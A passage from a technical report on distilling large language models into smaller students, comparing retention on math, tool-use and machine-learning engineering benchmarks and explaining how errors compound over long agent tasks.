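|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 70.0% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 60.0% (86%) | 33.3% (80%) | 68.3% (85%) | 60.4% (90%) | 55.5% (86%) |
| Llama student, 70B | 55.0% (79%) | 33.3% (80%) | 66.7% (83%) | 60.8% (91%) | 54.0% (83%) |
| Qwen student, 14B | 49.2% (70%) | 31.7% (76%) | 68.3% (85%) | 54.7% (82%) | 51.0% (79%) |

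The same students kept 91%, 88% and 87% of R1's score on AIME 2024. Their retention is 5 to 8 points lower on the new competitions, but R1's own average is also 15 points below its AIME 2024 score, so harder problems could explain the difference. The log-odds gaps between R1 and the students support this explanation because they are similar on both sets of problems. They average 0.44, 0.50 and 0.63 over the four new competitions, compared with 0.40, 0.53 and 0.54 on AIME 2024.

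The Qwen3 report gives the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student a score of 49.6% on AIME 2025, which raised the suspicion that leaked problems had inflated the Qwen students' retention on AIME 2024. MathArena measured 60.0% for the same student on AIME 2025, which weakens that suspicion. R1's score also varies between testers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 75% on AIME 2025, 5 points above MathArena's figure. By MathArena's formula, a score of 60% from four attempts at each of 30 problems has a standard error of 4.5 points. The uncertainty about how a model would do on other problems is larger, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

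Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that AIME 2024 had leaked into the training data of leading models. The two findings are compatible because a leak that helps a teacher and its students equally raises all their scores without changing the gap between them.

The smaller GPT-5 models show similar retention. Across AIME, HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC, GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, GPT-5 mini 87.5% and GPT-5 nano 78.4%, so nano kept 86% of GPT-5's score. These competitions are a weaker test of unfamiliar problems because they took place before OpenAI released the models.

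### Subjects that the training left out

Losses are much larger when a student is trained on one subject and tested on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with RL by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned from correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, while the other trained by RL without a teacher.

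| Test | What it covers | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
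| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| CoQA | Conversation about a text | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval | Recognizing invented content | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The distilled model trails the RL-trained one by only 0.15 in log-odds on AIME 2024, but by 0.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.2 on IFEval, and it is slightly ahead on planning. A difference in one general ability couldn't easily produce that pattern, so imitation training on mathematics seems to have damaged specific abilities. Both models still improved on science and planning without being trained on either, so the damage was not universal.

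Some of the lowest scores probably reflect how the model formatted its answers. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3%, far below chance, suggests that the distilled model rarely answered in a format the scoring program accepted. The model may still be able to recognize invented content, but that would not help a user who needs a plain yes or no.

Huan and colleagues also trained a third copy on short solutions, which Qwen3-32B had written with its reasoning mode off. This copy scored 66.1% on MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, which was nearly as high as before training. Long reasoning therefore probably caused the other copy's loss on that test. But the third copy scored only 23.5% on LiveCodeBench and 41.4% on IFEval, about as low as the copy trained on long reasoning. Boizard and colleagues' explanation, that small students handle the reasoning format badly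 outside their own subject, therefore accounts for only part of the loss.

To find the cause, Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had moved the model from its starting point. Imitation changed the model's next-token probabilities more than RL did, on mathematics and elsewhere, plausibly because the teacher's text can push the model toward words it would rarely have produced. A second measure, based on the model's internal activity, is weaker evidence that larger shifts caused the harm. On the non-reasoning tests, where imitation did the most harm, the shift was nearly the same for both, at 38.2 after imitation and 36.9 after RL.

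They also tested more than 20 published models and found that those trained by RL generally transferred their gains to other subjects better than those trained by imitation. These models differ in size, data and starting point, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

A later result suggests that distillation hurts performance on unfamiliar problems when the student trains on text it did not generate, rather than because it has a teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student only on mathematics, with a smaller model specialized in mathematics scoring the student's own text.

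| Model | GPQA Diamond | IFBench (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 38.9% | 26.3% |
| Small specialist (teacher) | 51.8% | 26.0% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 54.4% | 25.9% |
| Student after the modified method | 56.5% | 27.0% |

The student gained 15.5 points on science and surpassed its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* attributes the 0.4-point fall on IFBench to a limitation acquired from the specialist, but a change that small could easily be noise. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, instruction following fell by 27 points. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and instruction-following tests, but it fits the view that a student keeps more of its existing abilities when it learns from its own text.

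Many published students, including those distilled from R1, had broader training than Huan and colleagues' model. The large losses in this experiment therefore show a risk of narrow imitation, but other students may not lose as much.

### Tasks of a different kind

A model can solve mathematics problems well yet check solutions poorly, even though the two tasks require much of the same mathematics. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) gave models altered solutions to mathematics problems and tested whether they could accept valid alternative steps and reject subtly invalid ones. Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba distilled, scores 97% on MATH-500 but located errors in the altered solutions correctly only 14% of the time. gpt-oss-20b did so only 24% of the time.

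The missing skill was easy to teach. Qwen3-14B reached 82% with task-specific fine-tuning and extra computation at test time. Training on a teacher's written explanations raised gpt-oss-20b to 59%, but the same method worked poorly for Qwen3-14B. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) likewise found that teachers from distant model families often gave worse results. A low score on an unfamiliar task may thus reflect only a lack of training on that task, and a developer who knows the tasks in advance may be able to correct it.

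Another unfamiliar task is to continue from reasoning that has already gone wrong. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) measures recoverability, a model's ability to return to correct reasoning after being misled. It tested small Qwen2.5 students trained on text from three 32-billion-parameter teachers. The students did about equally well on MATH-500, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than those taught by QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B had the same weakness, so its students had not lost this ability in distillation. Their MATH-500 scores did not reveal the difference in recoverability.

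*Interaction Scaling* (2026) directly compares a teacher and its student on unfamiliar tasks. The student was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 37 of the teacher's successful trajectories. The teacher solved 20 of 44 out-of-distribution tasks with one attempt at each. The student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another, about half the teacher's score. Counting a task as solved if either run succeeded raises the student's score to 70% of the teacher's, but this gives the student two attempts at each task and the teacher one.

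The log-odds gap between this student and its teacher is only about 1.0, even though the student keeps just half of its teacher's score and larger students keep 80% or 90% on headline benchmarks. R1's student of the same size trails R1 by 1.0 to 1.5 in log-odds on the four headline benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. The teachers and tests differ, but the comparison shows that a small model's general weakness, together with hard tasks, could explain a result this low without any special difficulty with unfamiliar problems.

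The length of the reasoning in the training examples also mattered. On 18 hard tasks held back from training, the student solved 8 when the examples contained up to 1,500 characters of reasoning. It solved 3 when the limit was 3,000 characters, 2 when it was 1,000, and 1 when the examples had no reasoning. Without reasoning, 67% of its retries were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 10% for the 1,500-character version. Counts this small are unreliable, especially since that version was picked as the best of several, but they suggest that some of a student's apparent limits come from training text that doesn't suit it.

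*EKLAV* (2026) cites controlled studies by Zhao and colleagues that found more drastic failures. The models reasoned almost perfectly on problems like those in their training data, but their performance collapsed after moderate changes to the task, length or format.

### Gains from distillation during pretraining

Distillation can also make a student better on unfamiliar text. Lu and Liu measured this during pretraining, using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote:

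perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t ln P(x_t | x_<t) )

T is the number of tokens in the text, and P(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Lu and Liu's main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. Its loss compared its predictions with both the actual next token and the teacher's probabilities. They repeated the training with 24 teachers, which had between 0.7 and 8 billion parameters and had trained on between 10 and 300 billion tokens. They compared each distilled student with an undistilled model of the same size that trained on the same text in the same order.

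Distillation improved perplexity by up to 4.3% on new text from the same source as the training data, and by up to 8.9% on average across 11 other collections, including code, legal judgments, medical papers and text in several languages. The gain was larger on the other collections for 23 of the 24 teachers. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text from the training source and 3.5% on the other collections. With a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student's perplexity was 3.2% worse on text from the training source but 1.4% better on the other collections.

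The percentages measure improvement over the twin, not closeness to the teacher. The twin's average perplexity on unfamiliar text was 15.7, so an 8.9% improvement would lower it to about 14.3. The teacher that produced this improvement scored 10.6. Distillation therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the twin and the teacher. On familiar text, distillation from the same teacher closed about an eighth of the gap.

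Two features of the experiment make the result look slightly better than it is. Lu and Liu tried six ways of weighting the teacher's probabilities and reported the best one for each kind of test, an option they didn't have for the twin. Some of the 11 collections, such as Wikipedia articles and general web pages, are also fairly similar to educational web text. Neither can explain why the advantage on unfamiliar text appeared with almost every teacher.

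Lu and Liu's gains are compatible with the losses that Huan and colleagues found, because the two experiments trained models at different stages and on different material. Lu and Liu's student was distilled during pretraining, when it was still learning language in general and had few established abilities to lose. It trained on billions of tokens about many subjects, with the teacher's probabilities as an extra guide. Huan and colleagues started with a model that already had broad abilities and trained it on solutions from a single subject, which could overwrite its abilities in other areas.

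The measures differ as well. A perplexity test supplies the correct text up to each token, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes or put an answer in a required form. A student could improve its perplexity on legal judgments by 8.9% and still answer a legal question badly. Lu and Liu also tested accuracy on 15 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The best teacher improved the student's scores by an average of 4.3%, which is less than two percentage points on the twin's average of 40.1%.

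Lu and Liu's findings are more relevant to models such as Ministral 3, which learned from a teacher's probabilities on a large scale, than to R1's students, which DeepSeek only fine-tuned.

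## Multi-step work with tools

At each step, an agent writes a tool call, such as a search query or a few lines of Python, reads the result and decides what to do next. Research tasks can take hundreds of steps, so a student that is slightly less reliable than its teacher at each step can be much less reliable over the whole task.

### How small differences per step grow

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then pⁿ, which equals 50% when

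n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. That length rises to 138 steps at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The evaluation group METR also uses a 50% threshold for its time horizons, but it measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human.

The table compares an invented teacher that gets 99.5% of its steps right with a student that gets 99% right.

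| Steps in the task | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 95% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 60% | 0.98 |
| 300 | 22.2% | 4.9% | 22% | 1.71 |

The log-odds gap grows with task length, so a larger gap on long tasks doesn't prove that the student lost a separate skill for long tasks. The ratio of task lengths is steadier, since at any required success rate this student can handle tasks about half as long as its teacher can. Unlike a ratio of capabilities, this ratio is also meaningful, because the number of steps has a true zero.

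If a model gets each step right with probability p and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). A 99% model that repairs half its errors performs like a 99.5% model, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it performs like a 99.9% model. A student that keeps its teacher's accuracy but no longer checks its work can therefore do much worse on long tasks, and a test with one short answer may not show the loss. Repairs also take extra steps, and some errors, such as overwriting the only copy of a file, cannot be repaired.

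Real steps are not independent. Some tasks suit a model better than others, which makes the formula too pessimistic. A model could average 99% of steps right by getting every step right on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. It would then complete 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with the formula's 37%. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an early error can make later ones more likely. For example, a model that misreads its goal at the start may get most of the later steps wrong.

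### Endurance when the plan is given

A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or makes slips while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested only for such slips, by giving each model the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words, given one per turn. At every turn the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the result.

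The main experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all of which had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models then went much longer without a mistake, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would be at most about 95.5%.

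A short test can easily miss such differences. A model that gets 97% of single steps right has about a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score on a test of 100 single steps, but by the formula it would fail half of all 23-step tasks. A model that gets 99.9% right would usually get a perfect score on the same test, and its tasks could be 30 times as long before it failed half of them.

Sinha and colleagues chose models to compare sizes, not matched pairs of teacher and student. Alibaba distilled the three smaller Qwen3 models, possibly from Qwen3-32B, but the comparison includes no undistilled models of the same sizes, so it can't show whether distillation affected the smaller models' endurance.

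The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that a long context causes some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect.

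Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and found it in larger models too. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a long list of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of errors as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the right answer rather than the likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, which may help because the model then reasons about each turn afresh.

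Other remedies worked less well:

- Deleting older turns helped models that didn't reason, but it suits only tasks in which the old details no longer matter.
- Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, until the extra text filled its context. It hardly helped the Qwen3 models that reasoned.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers brought only a small improvement.

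The leading models of 2025 differed widely in how many additions they could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, could do over 100. Much of what a student needs for long tasks may therefore come from learning to reason at length. R1's students were trained to do this on hundreds of thousands of examples.

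An agent with a Python interpreter would let a program do these sums. The experiment is therefore more relevant to steps that no program can take over, such as keeping track of which ideas have already failed. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from more realistic tests and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The share was 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks described in text. These shares depend on their reading of another team's notes, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

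### A ladder of tool-use tasks

Small open models can do short tool-use tasks about as well as GPT-5, but most fall behind once the right next step depends on an earlier result. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks in six tiers. The models used eight simple tools to search, compare and check records in a small database. To pass, a model had to give the right answer, use the required tools and avoid forbidden behavior such as inventing a tool. The table shows the pass rates of three open models and GPT-5.

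| Tier and new requirement | Step limit | Qwen3-14B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0: follow instructions without tools | 1 | 88% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| A: use one tool | 2 | 92% | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| B: pass one tool's result to another | 4 | 84% | 84% | 72% | 82% |
| C: choose the next step from a result | 6 | 16% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| D: combine sources and resolve conflicts | 8 | 4% | 16% | 32% | 42% |
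| E: plan a long task under lasting constraints | 10 | 4% | 16% | 0% | 10% |

No open model reliably reached 60% on tiers C, D or E, where "reliably" means that the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 60%. GPT-5 didn't reach 60% on these tiers either.

Qwen3-14B's score dropped between tiers B and C evidently more because the model had to choose a path than because the chains were longer. If it completes a two-call chain 84% of the time, compounding errors would still let it complete a six-call chain 59% of the time (0.84³). It passed only 16% of the tier C tasks, which allow at most six steps. General weakness doesn't explain the drop well either, because the model matched GPT-5 on tier B but trailed it by 35 points on tier C. With only five tasks in each tier, however, a few awkward ones could produce much of this pattern.

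Tier D gives better evidence than tier E of a gap between large and small models. GPT-5 scored 42% on tier D, while most of the open models scored 20% or less. Karmakar and Chatterjee see the clearest advantage for frontier models on tier E, because GPT-5 passed 5 of 49 runs there and Gemma 4 passed none of 125. But Ministral 3 8B, which Mistral made by pruning and distillation, scored higher than both on tier E, although its confidence interval overlaps with GPT-5's.

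Gemma 4 matched GPT-5 over all six tiers, at about 60% each, in large part because it led on tier A0. All nine of GPT-5's failures on that tier came from a single task, in which it summarized an incident in words that a keyword check didn't recognize. On the other five tiers, GPT-5 averaged 57% and Gemma 4 52%. But a solved task cost about $0.002 with Gemma 4 on the researchers' own computer, compared with $0.033 with GPT-5. On a rented graphics processor, Gemma 4 cost about a third as much as GPT-5.

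The two models failed tier E in different ways. GPT-5 mostly gave up early or described a plan without carrying it out. Gemma 4 ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and invented tools that didn't exist in 36%. This may explain why no change to the instructions helped every model:

- Telling the models that they must submit a decision raised Ministral 3 8B from no successes to five out of five on one tier E task, where it had been finding the answer but not submitting it. The same instruction did nothing for four other models.
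- Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5 from one success in nine attempts to four on that same task, but hardly helped elsewhere.
- Asking models to plan, act and submit in separate phases lowered the scores of all four models that tried it. Ministral 3 8B lost 33 points, often because it wrote a careful plan and then answered without using any tools.

Some low scores may reflect a poor fit between a model and the testing software. The 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 did no better than the 8-billion-parameter version on any tier, and it scored only 24% with a single tool. None of the open models is known to have been distilled from GPT-5, so AgentFloor doesn't show what distillation removes.

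### Learning from the teacher's trajectories

The simplest way to train a small agent is to have it imitate a large one. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and four smaller Qwen2.5 students. The teacher worked on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems by writing Python code, which could also search Wikipedia. They kept the trajectories that ended in a correct answer and trained the students on the teacher's thoughts and code. They left the tools' results out of the loss, since the student doesn't have to write those.

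They also had the teacher write the opening of an ordinary step-by-step solution before it began to act, which led to better-planned trajectories. At test time, they had the student write eight versions of each action, discarded any code that failed to run, and kept the action with the most common result. The table gives average scores on eight tests of facts and mathematics. The teacher, which had no special training as an agent, scored 46.0%.

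| Student | No agent training | Distilled | Distilled, with both additions | Retention, with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.5% | 39.9% | 42.6% | 93% |
| 3B | 21.2% | 33.6% | 36.6% | 80% |
| 1.5B | 7.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 66% |
| 0.5B | 1.8% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 48% |

Distillation helped the smallest students most because they could hardly act as agents beforehand and often wrote code that the software couldn't read. Learning to use tools also helped more than learning to reason without them. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored 36.6%, while a 7-billion-parameter student that Kang and colleagues trained on written reasoning alone scored 33.5%.

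The gap between student and teacher was wider on questions that needed more steps. The 7-billion-parameter student kept between 91% and 96% of its teacher's score on three tests whose questions combine two facts. It kept 77% on MuSiQue, whose questions are described as needing three. The log-odds gap was also larger on MuSiQue, at 0.34 against at most 0.19 on the other tests. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but MuSiQue's questions may also be harder in other ways.

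Small students also wrote more code that failed to run, and they searched less, often stopping at the first document they found even when it didn't contain the answer. Liu and colleagues found that their student also searched less, which matters because a small model relies on search for facts it can't store.

No agent in these experiments could take more than five steps.

### Correcting the first mistake

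A student that imitates complete trajectories rarely sees what to do after a mistake of its own. SCoRe, a method that Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, propose, deals with this by letting the student act first. The training runs as follows:

1. The student learns the basic format from a small set of the teacher's trajectories, about a fifth of the training data.
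2. It attempts new tasks alone. When it fails, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and replaces only that step, and the student continues from there. The teacher may step in up to five times.
3. The student trains on the corrected trajectories that ended in success, most of whose text it wrote itself.
4. Reinforcement learning then restarts the student just before its original mistake. A correct final answer earns the full reward. Otherwise, the student earns 0.5 for finding the teacher's correction and 0.1 for a valid step that differs from its mistake.

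A mathematical argument supports the method. Let ε be the student's error rate per step and H the number of steps. If the student has only imitated the teacher, its expected number of wrong steps can exceed the teacher's by up to

ε · H(H − 1) / 2

because after one error it may get every later step wrong. For SCoRe the limit is ε · H. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the limits are 49.5 and 1. At eight steps, they are only 0.28 and 0.08.

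The comparison is less favorable to SCoRe than it looks, because ε means something different in each case. For imitation, it is the error rate in situations that the teacher's trajectories reach, while for SCoRe it is the error rate in situations that the student reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. The argument assumes that the student copes well after a mistake, which is what the training is meant to achieve. Lyu and colleagues say that the result depends on its assumptions and doesn't guarantee that the problem is solved in practice.

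The experiments provide better support. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B, which received instructions but no training for these tasks. The table shows average scores.

| Model or training | Eight tests of mathematics and facts | Four deep-search tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 72B | 51.1 | 27.3 |
| Student, imitation only | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Student, imitation, then ordinary RL | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| Student, corrected trajectories | 46.1 | 25.4 |
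| Student, corrected trajectories, then RL | 52.3 | 30.5 |

Lyu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter student on only the first eight of their 12 benchmarks, although their summary says it closes the gap with its 72-billion-parameter teacher on all 12. On the deep-search tests, which include GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, the student was Qwen3-8B, a newer and slightly larger model.

The student's higher average on the first eight tests comes from mathematics. It averaged 43.8 on the four mathematics tests, compared with the teacher's 40.6. On the four factual tests it averaged 60.8, slightly below the teacher's 61.5. On MuSiQue the student scored 32.2 and the teacher 36.8.

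The claim that SCoRe closed the gap also needs a qualification, because the student had practiced on questions like those in the tests and the teacher hadn't. Giving the teacher the same reinforcement learning might have put it well ahead again. Imitation alone brought the student to 84% of the teacher's score, and the remaining improvement came from corrections and practice. The result is still encouraging for someone who wants a cheap agent for a known kind of task, but it is weaker evidence that a small model can replace a large one on tasks it hasn't been trained for.

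Practice taught the student to do things that it previously couldn't do even with help. It later solved about a quarter of 200 tasks that it had failed even after repeated corrections and that the researchers had kept out of training. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 such successes and attributed only 12% to instability, such as a tool call that the student had previously written in the wrong format. In most of the others, the student broke the task down better, searched better or checked its answer before submitting it. Checking is the kind of recovery that lets a model finish longer tasks, but these tasks allowed at most eight steps.

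### When a tool error misleads the teacher

On-policy distillation should also prepare a student for its own mistakes, but tools make this harder. In a plain written solution, a student usually drifts gradually from what its teacher would write. A faulty tool call abruptly adds a wrong result or an error message to the context, and the student builds on it. The teacher then has to score text that it would almost never have produced, and its scores become less reliable with each further error. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed this in 800 trajectories and designed a method that gives the teacher's scores less weight as the two models drift apart.

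For each step k, they calculate d_k, the average difference between the log-probabilities that student and teacher give to the student's tokens. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight of the teacher's scores at that step simplifies to

w_k = min(d_1 / d_k, 1.2)

If the student and teacher differ four times as much at step 5 as at step 1, the teacher's scores at step 5 count for a quarter as much. When the student returns to a sound approach, the difference d_k falls and the teacher's scores count for more again.

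Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with RL. The agents could run Python code, and the tests were GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and two years of AIME. The teacher averaged 61.6%. Both kinds of on-policy distillation in the table also include RL.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 17.1% |
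| SFT on example trajectories | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| RL | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 20.0% (33% retained) | 36.3% (59% retained) |
| SOD | 24.2% (39% retained) | 43.0% (70% retained) |

Training on example trajectories and RL each made the smallest student worse. Students trained by RL alone gradually stopped using their tools over several steps.

When Zhong and colleagues replaced the 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one, ordinary on-policy distillation gave the 0.6-billion-parameter student a lower average score. With SOD, the larger teacher produced better students at both sizes. The drop under ordinary distillation looks like another case of the capacity gap. It apparently came from trusting the teacher's scores where they were poor guidance, since changing the weights on those scores removed it.

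The teacher's scores are still useful after the student makes a mistake. In one variant, training ignored the scores for everything after the first faulty tool call, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 31.9%, compared with 43.0% with SOD. As training with SOD progressed, a growing share of trajectories drifted away from the teacher and then came back, which suggests that the students were learning to recover.

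Even so, SOD's better student kept only 70% of the score of a teacher little more than twice its size. The evidence for the method also comes from only one family of models and one tool.

### How long the tests are

All three training studies used short tasks, so they provide limited evidence about long ones. The last column applies the earlier formula to the invented pair, where the teacher gets 99.5% of steps right and the student gets 99%.

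| Study | Maximum length | Invented student's retention at that length |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 5 steps | 98% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 8 steps | 96% |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, hardest tier | 10 steps | 95% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 tool calls (typically 3 to 7 steps) | 92% |

Such a student's weakness would be hard to detect in tests of this length. At 300 steps, the student would succeed less than a quarter as often as its teacher. Machine-learning tasks that run for hours can easily need that many steps. Sinha and colleagues followed models for 100 turns, but they used a very simple task and did not train the models.

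Some developers now report high scores for small models on harder agentic tests. Nanbeige4.1-3B has about 3 billion parameters, and its developers report a score of 69.9 on GAIA. The best student in Lyu and colleagues' experiments scored 40.8, the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The results are not directly comparable, because Lyu and colleagues limited their agents to eight steps and short search extracts, without a web browser. Still, Nanbeige's result suggests that 3 billion parameters can be enough for multi-step research on the web.

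Long contexts may be a harder limit to overcome. AgenticQwen, which trains a set of small Qwen models for tool use, reports that the models have difficulty with them. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so this difficulty gets worse as the task goes on. The report is consistent with the running-totals experiment, in which long histories lowered the accuracy of small models even when every earlier answer was correct.

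## Machine-learning engineering tasks

Small models trained for machine-learning engineering now win about as many medals as frontier models on part of MLE-bench, a widely used benchmark. This is the best evidence so far that a small model can do work close to AI research. But the benchmark is small, and its tasks start from a question that somebody else has chosen.

### How MLE-bench works

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, into tests for AI agents. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), the agent receives a description of the competition, a dataset and a local validation server. It has to prepare the data, choose and train models, and write its predictions for test examples to a file. A grading program then compares the predictions with answers the agent never sees.

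The grading program ranks the score against those of the original human entrants and awards a gold, silver or bronze medal by Kaggle's rules. The medal thresholds vary between competitions. For example, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontis-MA1* that a solution for classifying leaves beat 94.5% of the human entrants and won bronze, while one for recognizing bird calls beat 88.9% and won silver. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal.

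An experienced engineer would need less than two hours for about 30% of the MLE-bench tasks, two to ten hours for half of them, and longer for the rest. Studies of small models mostly use MLE-bench Lite, the 22 tasks in the easiest group. Scores on the full set are lower. *The FM Agent* (October 2025) reported a medal rate of 43.6% on all 75 tasks, the highest of the systems it compared.

When Chan and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2024, their best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of the 75 competitions. Yang and colleagues list an o1-preview agent at 35.9% on the Lite tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from 2026, scores 37.9% on the same tasks without special training, with better hardware than the o1-preview agent but half the time. Small general models have therefore roughly caught up with the frontier of two years earlier on these tasks.

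Medals can overstate an agent's ability because the human entrants had only the tools of their time. In a competition from 2013, one small model won by fine-tuning an audio transformer, a type of network that didn't exist until years later. Solutions to old competitions are also online, so any of the models may have seen some in training. Both problems affect large and small models alike and matter more for comparisons with humans than for comparisons between models.

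### Training MLExpert

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. The harness lets the model decide whether to analyze the data, write code, run an experiment, go back to an earlier version or change which solution it will submit. Each task allows up to 3,000 steps and 12 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU.

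Compounding errors probably hurt a small model less than one would expect over so many steps, because an agent in a competition keeps its best solution so far and usually loses only time when an experiment fails.

Du and colleagues trained the model in three stages and tested it three times after each, which makes 66 attempts at a medal.

| After this stage | Medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
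| No further training | 37.9% | 25 |
| Imitation of general agent trajectories | 47.0% | 31 |
| Imitation of machine-learning and science trajectories | 62.1% | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 48 |

The first stage used coding and tool-use trajectories from the AI company StepFun. These weren't specific to machine learning, so the original model probably struggled partly with working as an agent.

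The second stage used only 636 trajectories. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote 412 of them on machine-learning tasks and 143 on scientific ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max wrote the other 81, all scientific. But the trajectories are long, totaling about 302 million tokens, and the model trained on them eight times. Du and colleagues excluded tasks that overlap with the tests.

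A teacher's trajectory may include a good solution followed by hours of changes that make it worse. Du and colleagues therefore selected and cut the machine-learning trajectories by their results:

1. They scored each submission from 0 to 1 by its place on the competition's leaderboard.
2. They discarded the trajectory if its best submission scored below 0.4.
3. They calculated how far the later submissions fell short of the best one, on average, as a fraction of the best score.
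4. If the shortfall was more than 5%, they cut the trajectory soon after the first submission to reach the best score. Otherwise they kept it up to about the last submission.

Suppose a teacher's submissions score 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.72. The last two average 0.71, which is 11% below the best score, so the student would learn from the trajectory only up to shortly after the second submission. If the last two had scored 0.79 and 0.78, their average would be 2% below the best, and the student would learn from all four.

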